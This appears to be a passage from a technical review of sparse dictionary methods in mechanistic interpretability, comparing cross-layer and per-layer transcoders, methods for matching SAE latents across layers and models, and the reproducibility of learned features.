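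The researchers' earlier write-up of the same work suggests returning to a sum of decoder lengths. A commenter there who tried this on a Qwen 3 model reported little change in how active latents were distributed across layers. The tanh may be the reason, since in the example above, summing the lengths would raise the penalty for four decoders only from 0.999 to almost exactly 1. The sum should make more difference for weakly active latents, or with a penalty that doesn't level off.

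### Does this happen in real language models?

The evidence from real models is suggestive. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents at the first layer as at later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers of active latents at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the top prediction came from latents at the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, but in the per-layer version the contribution built up steadily with depth.

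A pattern like this would also appear if the model computed many features early and then amplified them. The write-up acknowledges that a feature that persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to a shortcut past the layers in between.

In one case study of this disagreement, Gemma 2 2B continued the text of the MIT software licence, predicting "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, late latents for lists of present-tense verbs combined with latents for words related to selling. The verb latents also fired on 11 of 20 new texts containing such lists and on none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart to the verb latents in the cross-layer graph, which made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

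The experiment shows that the verb latents respond to a general pattern and can influence the output. It doesn't establish which graph is right overall, and the researchers accept that some of the per-layer transcoder's intermediate steps may be artifacts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) makes that possibility more plausible. It examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many latents closely matched a single MLP neuron. Only these latents corresponded reliably to something in the MLP. The others varied more between training runs and did not match the MLP's response to small changes in its input. A per-layer transcoder is therefore a doubtful standard for judging a cross-layer one. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread also shows that a transcoder can depart from the true mechanism on a problem as simple as computing absolute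 values.

Another reply, from a commenter on the write-up, is that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The commenter proposed testing the toy network on inputs other than 1 and −1. A simple lookup table could fail this test. Its four latents have the form $\text{ReLU}(\pm(a-b)\pm(c-d)-3)$, one for each choice of signs, and add up to the right answer for all 16 combinations of 1 and −1. But for $a=2$, $b=-1$, $c=1$ and $d=1$, the real network outputs 1 and the lookup table outputs 0. The researchers replied that two mechanisms can differ even if they agree on every input, so passing such a test wouldn't prove that a transcoder is faithful.

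Ameisen and colleagues had already run a version of this test by disturbing the 18-layer model and its replacement in the same way. They corrected the replacement's errors on the undisturbed prompt and held attention fixed in both models. One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the mismatch grew considerably over further layers. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosines. On this measure, letting latents span layers didn't make the replacement clearly less faithful, though both kinds of replacement predicted effects many layers away poorly.

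### Comparisons since then

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's suite of tools for Gemma 3, includes both kinds of multi-layer dictionary. It provides weakly causal crosscoders for all five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest. Each crosscoder covers only four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth.

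On an example prompt with the 1-billion-parameter model, the cross-layer transcoder needed fewer latents than per-layer transcoders to account for a given share of the influence on the output. This result agrees with the earlier one on path length, but it has the same weakness, since a dictionary that skipped real steps would also produce a smaller graph.

The crosscoders started from the latents of single-layer SAEs, excluding near-duplicates from later layers. After training, their decoders were still fairly similar to the SAE directions. McDougall and colleagues took this to mean that single-layer latents are good approximations to what a multi-layer dictionary needs, but it could also mean that training didn't move the decoders far from where they started. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem whether persistent features can be matched across neighbouring layers.

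Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, made a more direct comparison using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its image half has 12 layers and processes a token for each patch of the image, plus a summary token that represents the whole. The table gives the classification accuracy, in per cent, after transcoders replaced the MLPs at all 12 layers:

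| Images | Original model | Per-layer, all tokens | Cross-layer, all tokens | Per-layer, summary token only | Cross-layer, summary token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 53.89 | 51.12 | 61.40 | 61.74 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 39.54 | 39.12 | 43.22 | 43.36 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 70.10 | 68.90 | 80.46 | 80.86 |

The cross-layer transcoder was slightly better than the per-layer one for the summary token alone and slightly worse for all tokens. It had no clear advantage even though it could use more latents. Each layer could have 128 active latents, so at the last layer the per-layer transcoder could use 128 and the cross-layer one up to 1,536.

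The benefit of spanning layers may depend on the kind of token. Each layer's own latents accounted for most of its reconstructed output for image patches, while the contributions for the summary token came from many earlier layers. On ImageNet-100, rebuilding the last MLP's output from the four highest-scoring source layers kept accuracy at 80.56%, while leaving out the highest-scoring layer cut it to 74.94%. Chatzoudis and colleagues therefore call the scores faithful. The test shows that the scores identify the layers the transcoder's reconstruction depends on, but not that the original model sends information directly from those layers to the last one.

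Cost has limited such comparisons outside large companies. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 latents per layer, in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. The transcoder has 16 encoders and 136 decoders, and the model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, which gives the transcoder about 20 billion parameters, roughly 20 times as many as the model itself. Per-layer transcoders of the same width would have about 4.3 billion in total. The cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and this Llama model explained 70% to 80% of the variance and had replacement scores of about 0.8.

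Ameisen and colleagues suggest learning one linear map between each pair of layers and applying it to every latent, instead of giving each latent its own set of decoders. This may keep most of the benefit with far fewer parameters. It would work well if feature directions turn together, as Oskin found for concept directions in small models.

Another approach splits up the model's weights instead of using a dictionary of activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), such a method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than either type of transcoder trained on reconstruction error. Part of its advantage may come from its training objective, which was to match the model's final output. The study also describes a useful check on faithfulness. It replaces the MLPs one at a time or all together, gives each replacement either the original residual stream or one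 that contains earlier errors, and compares the results. Replacements that reproduced every MLP's computation exactly would score about the same each time.

### What the layers still share

When a latent's direction can change from layer to layer, only its activation pattern stays the same. That pattern is enough to label the latent by the texts that activate it. If a crosscoder latent fires on French text, the label "French" describes it equally well at layers 4 and 20.

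The pattern alone does not show that the layers contain the same feature. Suppose layer 4 detects that the text is French, and layer 20 responds by making French words more likely. Both signals are present on the same tokens, so a crosscoder can represent them with one latent that has a different direction at each layer. A researcher could describe this as one feature that has drifted or as two features, the first causing the second, and the training loss would be the same. The toy network is a more extreme case, because the transcoder attached the final answer to latents that could predict it from the inputs.

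Intervening on the latent can help separate these possibilities, but a latent with many decoders is hard to manipulate. Ameisen and colleagues warn that adding its decoder vector at every layer can count the same effect twice, because what the latent writes at layer 3 may partly be the model's response to what it wrote at layer 2. They avoid this by fixing the MLP outputs within a chosen range of layers and letting the model run normally afterwards. The measured effect depends on the range, and they typically chose the one that gave the largest effect.

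## Can separate dictionaries for each layer be matched afterwards?

Separately trained dictionaries match fairly well between neighbouring layers later in a network, but poorly in the first layers or between distant layers. In GPT-2's residual stream, a language model judged that about two thirds of the latent pairs matched between layers 5 and 6 had similar meanings, but only about a fifth of those matched between layers 5 and 11 did. However, a failed match is weak evidence that a feature changed between layers, because many latents also differ between two SAEs trained on the same layer.

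### Pairing latents by decoder direction

Suppose a researcher has one SAE for layer 12 and another for layer 13, each with 16,384 latents. The latents are in arbitrary order, so latent 7 in one SAE has no special relation to latent 7 in the other. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, treat this as an assignment problem. Their method, SAE Match, looks for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that makes the paired decoder vectors as close as possible in total:

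$$\min_\pi \sum_i \|d_i - d'_{\pi(i)}\|^2$$

Pairing doesn't change the length of any vector, so this is the same as maximising the sum of the dot products $d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$. Standard algorithms find the best pairing without trying every possible pairing, and they need only the SAEs' weights, not any text.

The one-to-one rule can match a latent to the second-closest latent in the other layer instead of the closest. Suppose two latents at layer 12 point at 30 and 80 degrees in a plane, and two at layer 13 point at 0 and 50 degrees. Both layer 12 latents are closest to the one at 50 degrees, with cosines of 0.94 and 0.87. If the 30-degree latent is matched to it, the 80-degree latent is left with the one at 0 degrees. Their cosine is only 0.17, which brings the total to 1.11. If the partners are swapped, both pairs have a cosine of 0.87 and the total is 1.73, so the algorithm swaps them.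 The rule also gives every latent a partner, including those with no real counterpart.

Balagansky and colleagues added a correction for scale. The JumpReLU SAEs they used have a learned threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent, and these thresholds grow with depth, as the norm of the residual stream does. Before comparing latents, SAE Match multiplies each decoder vector by its threshold and divides the encoder weights by the same number, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged. Each scaled decoder vector is then the smallest contribution its latent can make when active. With this correction, a language model rated more of the matched latents as having the same meaning.

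The main tests were on Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and used published descriptions of its latents. Almost no matched pairs had the same meaning in the early layers, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. When matching started at layer 10, 12 or 20, similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

Balagansky and colleagues attribute the failures in early layers mainly to large differences in how many latents are active in each SAE. Layer 2's SAE has 141 active on average, for example, while layer 3's has 59. Choosing SAEs with more similar numbers improved the results. But the SAEs for layers 5 to 9 all have between 68 and 73, so uneven sparsity can't fully explain the failures there. The early latents may also respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions unreliable. Matched latents in these layers fired together to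 some extent even when their descriptions had nothing in common.

In another test, the researchers skipped a layer. They encoded the stream before it, passed each activation to the matched latent at the next layer, and decoded with that layer's directions. Beyond layer 10, this did little damage to the model's predictions. But decoding with the original directions and using the result as the next layer's vector worked at least as well. The later layers change the stream so little that this test can't show whether the matches are right.

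### Tracing a latent back to its source

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* drops the one-to-one rule. For each latent in the stream after a layer, it finds the latent with the highest cosine in each of three places: the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. The pattern of cosines suggests where the latent came from:

| Best cosine in the earlier stream | Best cosine in the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
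|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over unchanged |
| High | High | Carried over and modified |
| Low | High | Newly written by this layer |
| Low | Low | Unknown |

To check these categories in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers recorded which of a latent's matched predecessors were active on the same token. In layers 0 to 5, many latents had no active predecessor. The pattern was steadier in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16, the share of latents carried over from the earlier stream rose, and after layer 18, the share that came only from the MLP fell. Late layers therefore seem to create fewer new features, which fits the better matches that Balagansky and colleagues found there.

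The researchers also removed a matched predecessor at layers 6, 12 and 18 to see whether the later latent switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one picked at random from the five closest, so a high cosine is some evidence of a causal link. The experiment only tested latents chosen by cosine, so it couldn't find causes that point in other directions. Droste and colleagues found many such causes in Pythia-160M, where in most strong interactions no contributing latent had a cosine of 0.7 or more.

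### Matching by context

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compare the contexts in which latents fire instead of their directions. The method has four steps:

1. For each latent, collect the tokens that activate it most strongly, and give each token a weight proportional to the activation. The weights add up to 1.
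2. Represent every token by its activation vector at one of the two layers, so that both latents' tokens lie in the same space.
3. Find the cheapest way to turn one latent's weights into the other's, where moving weight between two tokens costs more the further apart their vectors are. This minimum cost is called the Wasserstein distance.
4. Match each latent to the one at the other layer with the smallest distance.

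For example, suppose two latents fire on the same two tokens, which are a distance of 2 apart. One latent has weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the other has 0.5 on each. Matching them requires moving 0.25 of the weight from one token to the other, so the distance between the latents is $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$. Two latents can also be close without sharing any tokens. If one fires on French news and the other on French novels, the distance is small as long as the model represents the two kinds of text similarly.

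Cao and colleagues sampled 100 matched pairs for each comparison. A language model described each latent from its activating tokens, then judged whether the two descriptions were similar. The table gives the percentage it judged similar:

| SAEs trained on | Layers | By context | By nearest cosine | By assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
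| GPT-2, residual stream | 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

In GPT-2's residual stream, matching features by context works little better than matching by nearest cosine for neighbouring layers. On Gemma's MLP outputs, it finds nearly three times as many similar pairs as nearest cosine does. This difference makes sense because the residual stream carries vectors forward from earlier layers, whereas an MLP output contains only what that MLP adds, so two MLPs can respond to the same inputs but write along different directions.

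The test gives matching by context an advantage, because both the matches and the descriptions come from the tokens that activate a latent most. It also doesn't show that matched latents have the same effect. Cao and colleagues replaced latents with their matches and measured the model's prediction loss, but for neighbouring layers of Gemma the loss was nearly the same for every method (2.7477 to 2.7481).

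Chaining matches between neighbouring layers doesn't make distant layers easier to match. In GPT-2, matching each feature to the one with the highest cosine similarity in the next layer, from layer 5 through to layer 11, produced similar pairs 7.8% of the time, compared with 20.0% for matching the two layers directly. If each of the six steps succeeded independently at the 66.2% rate for layers 5 and 6, the chain would succeed $0.662^6 \approx 8\%$ of the time. Accumulated matching errors can therefore make a chain lose a feature that persists across the layers.

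### Two SAEs for the same layer also disagree

To interpret a failed match between layers, we need to know how well two dictionaries trained on the same layer match. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. They found this dependence on starting weights in three language models and with several kinds of SAE. It was stronger in TopK SAEs than in ReLU SAEs with a penalty on activations, even at the same sparsity.

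In a post about the same phenomenon, the research group EleutherAI reports that one pair of TopK SAEs shared about 53% of their latents. The overlap falls as the dictionary gets larger, and many of the unshared latents are interpretable. A latent can therefore be interpretable and still reflect only one of several ways to divide up the same activations.

Suppose 40% of the latents in an SAE for layer 12 have a close match at layer 13, and 50% have one in a second SAE for layer 12. Then 60% fail to match between layers, but 50% fail to match even within layer 12, so only the gap of 10 percentage points suggests that the layers differ. The main results of Balagansky and colleagues use one SAE per layer, so they can't separate differences between layers from differences between SAEs trained on the same layer.

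Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the most important latents were less reproducible than others in several models. They ranked latents by how much the prediction loss rose when they set each one to zero, and counted a latent as matched if another run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

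The cause is massive activations, the few very large values that can dominate a layer's variance. In the middle layers of the ten models tested, the first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. An SAE can reconstruct this direction in many ways. For example, it can produce the vector $(10, 0)$ with a single latent that has direction $(1,0)$ and activation 10, or with two latents that have directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ and activations of 6.25 each, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK allows either solution if its limit on active latents leaves room for the extra one, so different runs settle on different sets of latents.

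This cancellation also makes the latents look important. If we remove the first of the two, the reconstruction becomes $(5, -3.75)$, which has a large error in a direction where the original vector was zero. In four models, removing only the part of each top latent outside the dominant direction did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent.

Delisle and Tan tried two remedies. The first penalises the sum of the activations, which favours the single latent in the example because the sum is 10 instead of 12.5. In GPT-2, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred across runs from 6.4% to 94.9%. The second removes the first principal component before training and adds it back to the reconstruction. In affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. But the share across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so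 most of the disagreement between runs has some other cause.

These results matter for matching layers because a massive activation stays nearly constant from layer to layer once it appears. Two layers can share its direction exactly, but their SAEs may still reconstruct it from different latents. Matching would then fail for some of the most influential latents even though the direction had not changed. Gemma 2 2B, the model in the main SAE Match tests, is less affected. At its middle layer, 87% of the top 50 latents recurred.

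A dominant component also makes explained variance a poor test of matching. When Cao and colleagues used layer 5 latents to reconstruct layer 6 of GPT-2, or the reverse, every method explained about 98.7% of the variance. One of these methods chose latents by their estimated effect on the target, and only 8.6% of its pairs had similar meanings. Delisle and Tan found that one component held 97% of the variance at GPT-2's middle layer. If one component held the same share in Cao and colleagues' data, the unexplained 1.3% could be more than 40% of the variance outside that component.

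### When direction and activation disagree

The proof by Suvorikova and colleagues that direction and activation can disagree completely, even when the reconstruction is perfect, uses two simple constructions.

In the first, every activation vector is a positive multiple $z$ of a single direction $g$. One latent fires when $z \le 2$ and another when $z > 2$, both with decoder direction $g$. Together they reconstruct every vector exactly. The cosine between them is 1, but they never fire on the same input, so their activation similarity is 0. This similarity is

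$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t a_t\, b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_t b_t^2}}$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the activations of latents $j$ and $k$ on input $t$.

In the second construction, every vector is $z(g_1 + g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ at right angles. One latent has direction $g_1$, the other has $g_2$, and both have activation $z$. The reconstruction is again exact, but now the cosine is 0 and the activation similarity is 1. Ordinary SAE training would discourage this solution, because one latent along $g_1 + g_2$ could replace both. The same pair of scores is more plausible between layers, where a feature can change direction while firing on the same tokens.

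Similarity of effect is partly tied to activation. Suvorikova and colleagues compare the changes in the model's output when each latent is removed. For small changes, these are approximately linear. If a matrix $J$ converts changes in the activation vector into changes in the output, and is the same for every input, then

$$\text{causal similarity} = \rho \cdot \cos(J d_j,\ J d_k)$$

A cosine can't exceed 1, so the size of the causal similarity can't exceed $\rho$. Two latents that rarely fire together can't have a high causal similarity, even if their effects look the same when each one fires. In a real network, $J$ varies with the input, and the bound becomes a version of $\rho$ weighted toward inputs on which the latents have large effects.

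Two latents can have similar activations and a high cosine between their directions, yet affect the output differently. Suppose their directions are proportional to $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Their cosine is 0.98. If only the $v$ component affects the rest of the network, the two latents push the output in opposite directions, and their causal similarity is $-\rho$.

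All these results assume that both SAEs are at the same place in the network. Across layers, we can still compare activations token by token, as well as changes in the final output. The bound by $\rho$ also holds when each layer has its own fixed $J$, by the same argument. But a cosine between decoder directions at different layers is meaningful only after choosing how directions at one layer correspond to directions at the other.

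In the residual stream, the natural choice is to compare directions in their existing coordinates, as SAE Match and feature flow do. This is the right way to test whether a direction stays the same, but it can miss features that rotate together. In Oskin's small models, concept directions rotated by about 29 degrees per layer. Two such rotations in the same plane would reduce the cosine similarity between a feature's original and final directions to 0.53, below a matching threshold of 0.7, even though one rotation could align all the features. A researcher who applies that rotation before matching will find more matches, but can no longer conclude that the original directions persisted.

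### Latents that split or absorb others

Two dictionaries may also divide the same feature differently. One SAE might have a single latent for French, while another has one for French news and one for French fiction, and all three latents might have the same direction. If news accounts for 64% of the French latent's energy (its average squared activation) and fiction for 36%, the French latent's activation similarity is $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$ with the news latent and $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$ with the fiction latent. A one-to-one matching can pair the French latent with only one of them.

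Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport to allow partial matches. Their method compares two whole dictionaries by moving weight between latents, unlike that of Cao and colleagues, which moves weight between tokens to compare one pair of latents. Each latent starts with its share of its dictionary's total energy, which the method distributes among the other dictionary's latents. It treats latents that fire together as closer and minimises the average distance the energy moves. In the French example, 64% goes to the news latent and 36% to the fiction latent.

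The same approach handles absorption. Suppose one SAE has separate latents for words starting with S and for the word "short", while a second SAE represents both features with a single latent when the word is "short". If that word accounts for 20% of the first SAE's S latent's energy, the method assigns 80% of the S latent's weight to the second SAE's latent for the other S words and 20% to its latent for "short". These exact shares hold in simplified cases with no other latents and, for absorption, where the two activations are proportional whenever they overlap. In a full dictionary, other latents can also receive some of this weight.

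In one test, researchers trained five small SAEs on a language model trained on simple children's stories. Two latents from different SAEs both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On texts about families, 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. The first latent is therefore almost entirely contained in the second, which also covers other things, and a yes-or-no match would not show this.

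Weak latents caused more than their share of the disagreement. In larger SAEs for three models, the weak latents that together held 10% of the energy accounted for 28% to 40% of the total disagreement. This is a reason to be cautious about rare features, which often have little energy and may be the ones a safety team wants to follow.

### How much is carried over, and how much is new?

Researchers can also train dictionaries to correspond, rather than matching them afterwards. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train each layer's latents to predict the next layer's. In the first phase, a sparse network with 64 active latents at each layer predicts the stream after that layer from the stream before it. The second phase allows only 32 active latents and works backwards from the output. The last layer's latents are trained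 to reproduce the model's predictions. At every earlier layer, the next layer's fixed encoder converts the predicted vector into latent activations, and training pushes these towards the real ones.

To see how clearly latents correspond, the researchers multiplied each decoder direction by the next layer's encoder weights, which gives the strength of each latent's link to every latent in that next layer. In GPT-2 Large, the five strongest links made up 54.5% of a latent's total link strength on average. The figure was 37.4% for crosscoders, 27.2% for separate TopK SAEs and 20.7% for a design with one shared encoder and a separate decoder for each layer. The shared-encoder design also did worst at preserving the model's output, so forcing layers to use the same latents doesn't by itself create good correspondences.

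Latents in GPT-2 Large changed in several ways along their strongest links from layer to layer. A latent for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" had a clear successor at each layer from 14 to 17. A latent for speech split into separate latents for what was said and who said it. A latent for local syntax gradually lost its successor.

Kaneko and colleagues measured how well a linear function of one layer's encoder readings, taken before TopK, predicted those at the next layer. The average $R^2$ across eight models was 0.587. As a control for carry-over, they also used each layer's vector unchanged in place of a learned prediction, which gave an average of 0.323. More than half of the measured predictability was therefore available without learning any correspondence.

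The higher score doesn't mean that 59% of the model's own features carry over. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of correspondence overlap with their training objective. The encoder readings are also linear functions of the stream, so with enough latents they contain all its information, whichever dictionary produced them. A higher $R^2$ should then mainly mean that the next layer's encoder reads directions that are easier to predict. Better independent evidence is that removing the most active latents changed the model's output more than it did for most of the alternatives.

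*ReSAE* approaches the question from the other side, by training each later SAE only on what an affine map (a matrix plus a constant offset) can't predict from an earlier layer:

$$r = h_{\text{later}} - (A\,h_{\text{earlier}} + c)$$

The method reconstructs the later layer by applying the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and adding the SAE's output. If French text has direction $v$ at the earlier layer and the map correctly predicts its direction at the later layer, the later SAE doesn't need a latent for French.

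The maps explained much of the later layers' variance in Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B, though in Gemma the share fell as the selected layers got further apart. But explained variance may overstate how many features persist. Delisle and Tan found that one component accounts for about 96% of the variance at Pythia-1.4B's middle layer and 70% at Gemma-2-9B's, so a map could score well by predicting little besides that component.

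The effect on the model's predictions is more informative. The researchers replaced several layers of Gemma-2-9B with reconstructions in a single run, so each SAE's input included the errors of earlier ones. The prediction loss rose by 0.74 to 1.09 with ReSAE and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs. The geometric mean probability of the correct next token therefore fell to between 34% and 48% of its original value with ReSAE, and to between 9% and 20% with ordinary SAEs. ReSAE had this advantage even though it reconstructed less of the total variance than ordinary SAEs, at least in Pythia-1.4B. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better in this kind of test when few latents were active.

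Separating out the predictable part makes some interventions less effective. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs were usually better than ReSAEs at removing a misleading cue from a classifier without harming the information it needed. The ReSAE latents that the researchers removed also seem to have carried useful signals.

The content ReSAE leaves for the later SAE is also "new" only in a narrow sense, because the affine map already accounts for anything the intervening layers compute as a linear function of the earlier vector, even if they write it along a new direction. Oskin found that such linear functions make up about three quarters of what a layer adds in small models, so ReSAE would classify much newly written content as carried over.

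The map could still help to match ordinary SAEs, because $A d_i$ predicts latent $i$'s direction at the later layer. A researcher could compare that prediction with the later decoder directions instead of assuming that $d_i$ stays the same. However, the map comes from correlations in the data. If French texts also tend to be formal, $A$ may send part of the French direction towards a formality feature that the French signal doesn't cause. To find where the model itself sends the direction, the researcher would have to change the French signal at the earlier layer and measure the effect at the later one.

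## Can one dictionary serve several models?

One dictionary can describe several language models almost as well as separate dictionaries can, as long as each model has its own map into and out of it. In the best example so far, a dictionary shared by four models with one to two billion parameters leaves about 20% of the variance unexplained, compared with 17% when each model has its own SAE. Without such a map, a dictionary can fail completely, even on the same model trained from different starting weights.

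Two separately trained models have no common coordinates, so researchers need a map from one model's coordinates to the other's to compare feature directions. They can compare the features' activation patterns or effects without one.

### Comparing the dictionaries themselves

SVCCA and RSA usually compare how two layers represent the same inputs. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used them to compare two dictionaries instead. Each row of their data matrices is a latent's decoder direction, not an input's activation vector. The method has four steps:

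1. Run the same text through both models and pair each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activations correlate with it most. This requires models that split text into the same tokens.
2. Drop latents with punctuation, spaces or padding among their five strongest tokens, pairs with no strong token in common, and cases where several latents chose the same partner.
3. Put the remaining decoder directions into two matrices, with the two members of a pair in the same row, and compute SVCCA and RSA.
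4. Shuffle the pairs and compute the scores again, to see what chance would give.

Both measures ignore rotation, so they test whether the latents are arranged similarly in the two models. For example, in both models a latent for Monday might be close to one for Tuesday and far from one for anger.

Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, each near the middle of its model, had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. Their RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. Middle layers also scored highest in the comparisons of Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and of Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B. Early layers scored much lower, and results for the first layer were not statistically significant. Lan and colleagues suggest that the first layer may contain few meaningful features.

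The scores don't come only from patterns in the text. When the researchers compared SAEs for Pythia-70M with SAEs for a version of it with random weights, both measures gave very low scores.

### The scores describe a selected minority

Filtering typically left about 20% of the pairs (the range was roughly 10% to 30%). For example, the SAEs for layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M had 32,768 latents each. The token filters left 8,170 pairs, and removing shared partners left 4,796, or 15% of the original number. A high score therefore applies only to the minority of latents whose activations were already similar.

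The filters use activations and tokens, while the scores use decoder directions, so this selection doesn't make the result circular. But the random baseline only shuffles the pairs that passed the filters. A score above this baseline therefore shows that the pairing carries information about the directions, but not that the two dictionaries are similar as a whole.

The filters can change the score a lot. For one pair of Pythia layers, removing shared partners raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. In a test with two SAEs for a one-layer model, dropping latents for full stops and padding raised it from 0.73 to 0.94, while dropping latents for seven randomly chosen tokens had no effect.

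Lan and colleagues give a plausible reason to exclude punctuation. A model's vector at an exclamation mark may hold information about the whole sentence, so two latents that fire on "!" could represent names in one model and food in the other. But excluding punctuation could also remove latents for properties of whole sentences, which may be among the most useful for monitoring.

The share of pairs that remains also depends on how much data the SAEs were trained on. With SAEs trained on 100 million tokens instead of about 8 billion, only 2% to 4% of pairs remained. A low share is therefore weak evidence that two models have different features.

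### Why SVCCA is so much higher than RSA

The scores for small groups of related latents help explain the gap. The table compares layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M. The last column is the average absolute correlation between two unrelated lists of $n$ numbers, about $0.80/\sqrt{n}$.

| Group | Latents ($n$) | RSA | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled pairs | $0.80/\sqrt{n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
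| Time | 228 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The last two columns are almost identical, which suggests that SVCCA kept only about one direction per model. If it had kept three, chance correlations would have raised the shuffled score for 24 latents to roughly 0.3. A score of 0.70 may therefore mean that the strongest axis of variation among the paired latents is similar in both models, and that most of the other dimensions barely affect the score.

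RSA is much stricter here because it uses every dimension. In a stream of 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions of length 1 nearly always have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the distance between them is between 1.38 and 1.44. RSA ranks all these distances, and for most pairs of latents the order depends on small accidental overlaps that would not be expected to recur in another model.

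Noise also lowers RSA more than SVCCA. Suppose each direction in one model is a rotated copy of its partner plus noise, with a correlation of 0.70. The dot products between latents then correlate at only about $0.70^2 = 0.49$, because each involves two noisy copies. The RSA score of 0.195, which is well above chance but far from a match, is therefore a better summary of how similar the whole arrangement is.

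### One rotation between two training runs

A more direct test is to train an SAE on one model and use it on another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) did this with nine copies of Pythia-70M that EleutherAI had trained from different random starting weights, using an SAE trained on the first copy. The SAE's average FVU on the other copies ranged from 0.25 to 3.11 across seven places in the residual stream. At every place after the first few layers it was above 1, which is worse than always returning the average activation.

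McCann then fitted a Procrustes rotation at each place, using one batch of text. After this alignment, the same SAE had an FVU of only 0.01 to 0.15, with the worst result at the input to the first layer. In a two-layer model trained to match brackets, rotation brought the explained variance to within 2.5 percentage points of the SAE's result on its own model.

The rotations were about as large as those between unrelated sets of axes. For a rotation $R$ in $d$ dimensions,

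$$\|R-I\|_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\text{Tr}(R)$$

and the trace of a random rotation is close to 0. With $d=512$, the expected distance is $\sqrt{1{,}024} = 32$, and the measured average was 31.99. This is unsurprising, because nothing in training ties one copy's axes to another's. The more useful result is that a single rotation was enough to restore most of the reconstruction quality.

But good reconstruction doesn't show that the copies share features. In the bracket-matching model, the SAE also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A rotation that aligned only the covariances could therefore restore most of the score.

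The activations of individual latents are better evidence, and they only partly recovered. McCann ran the same text through the two Pythia copies and compared each latent's activations. The rotation raised the average correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44. After the rotation, 15% to 51% of latents had a correlation above 0.5, depending on the place in the model.

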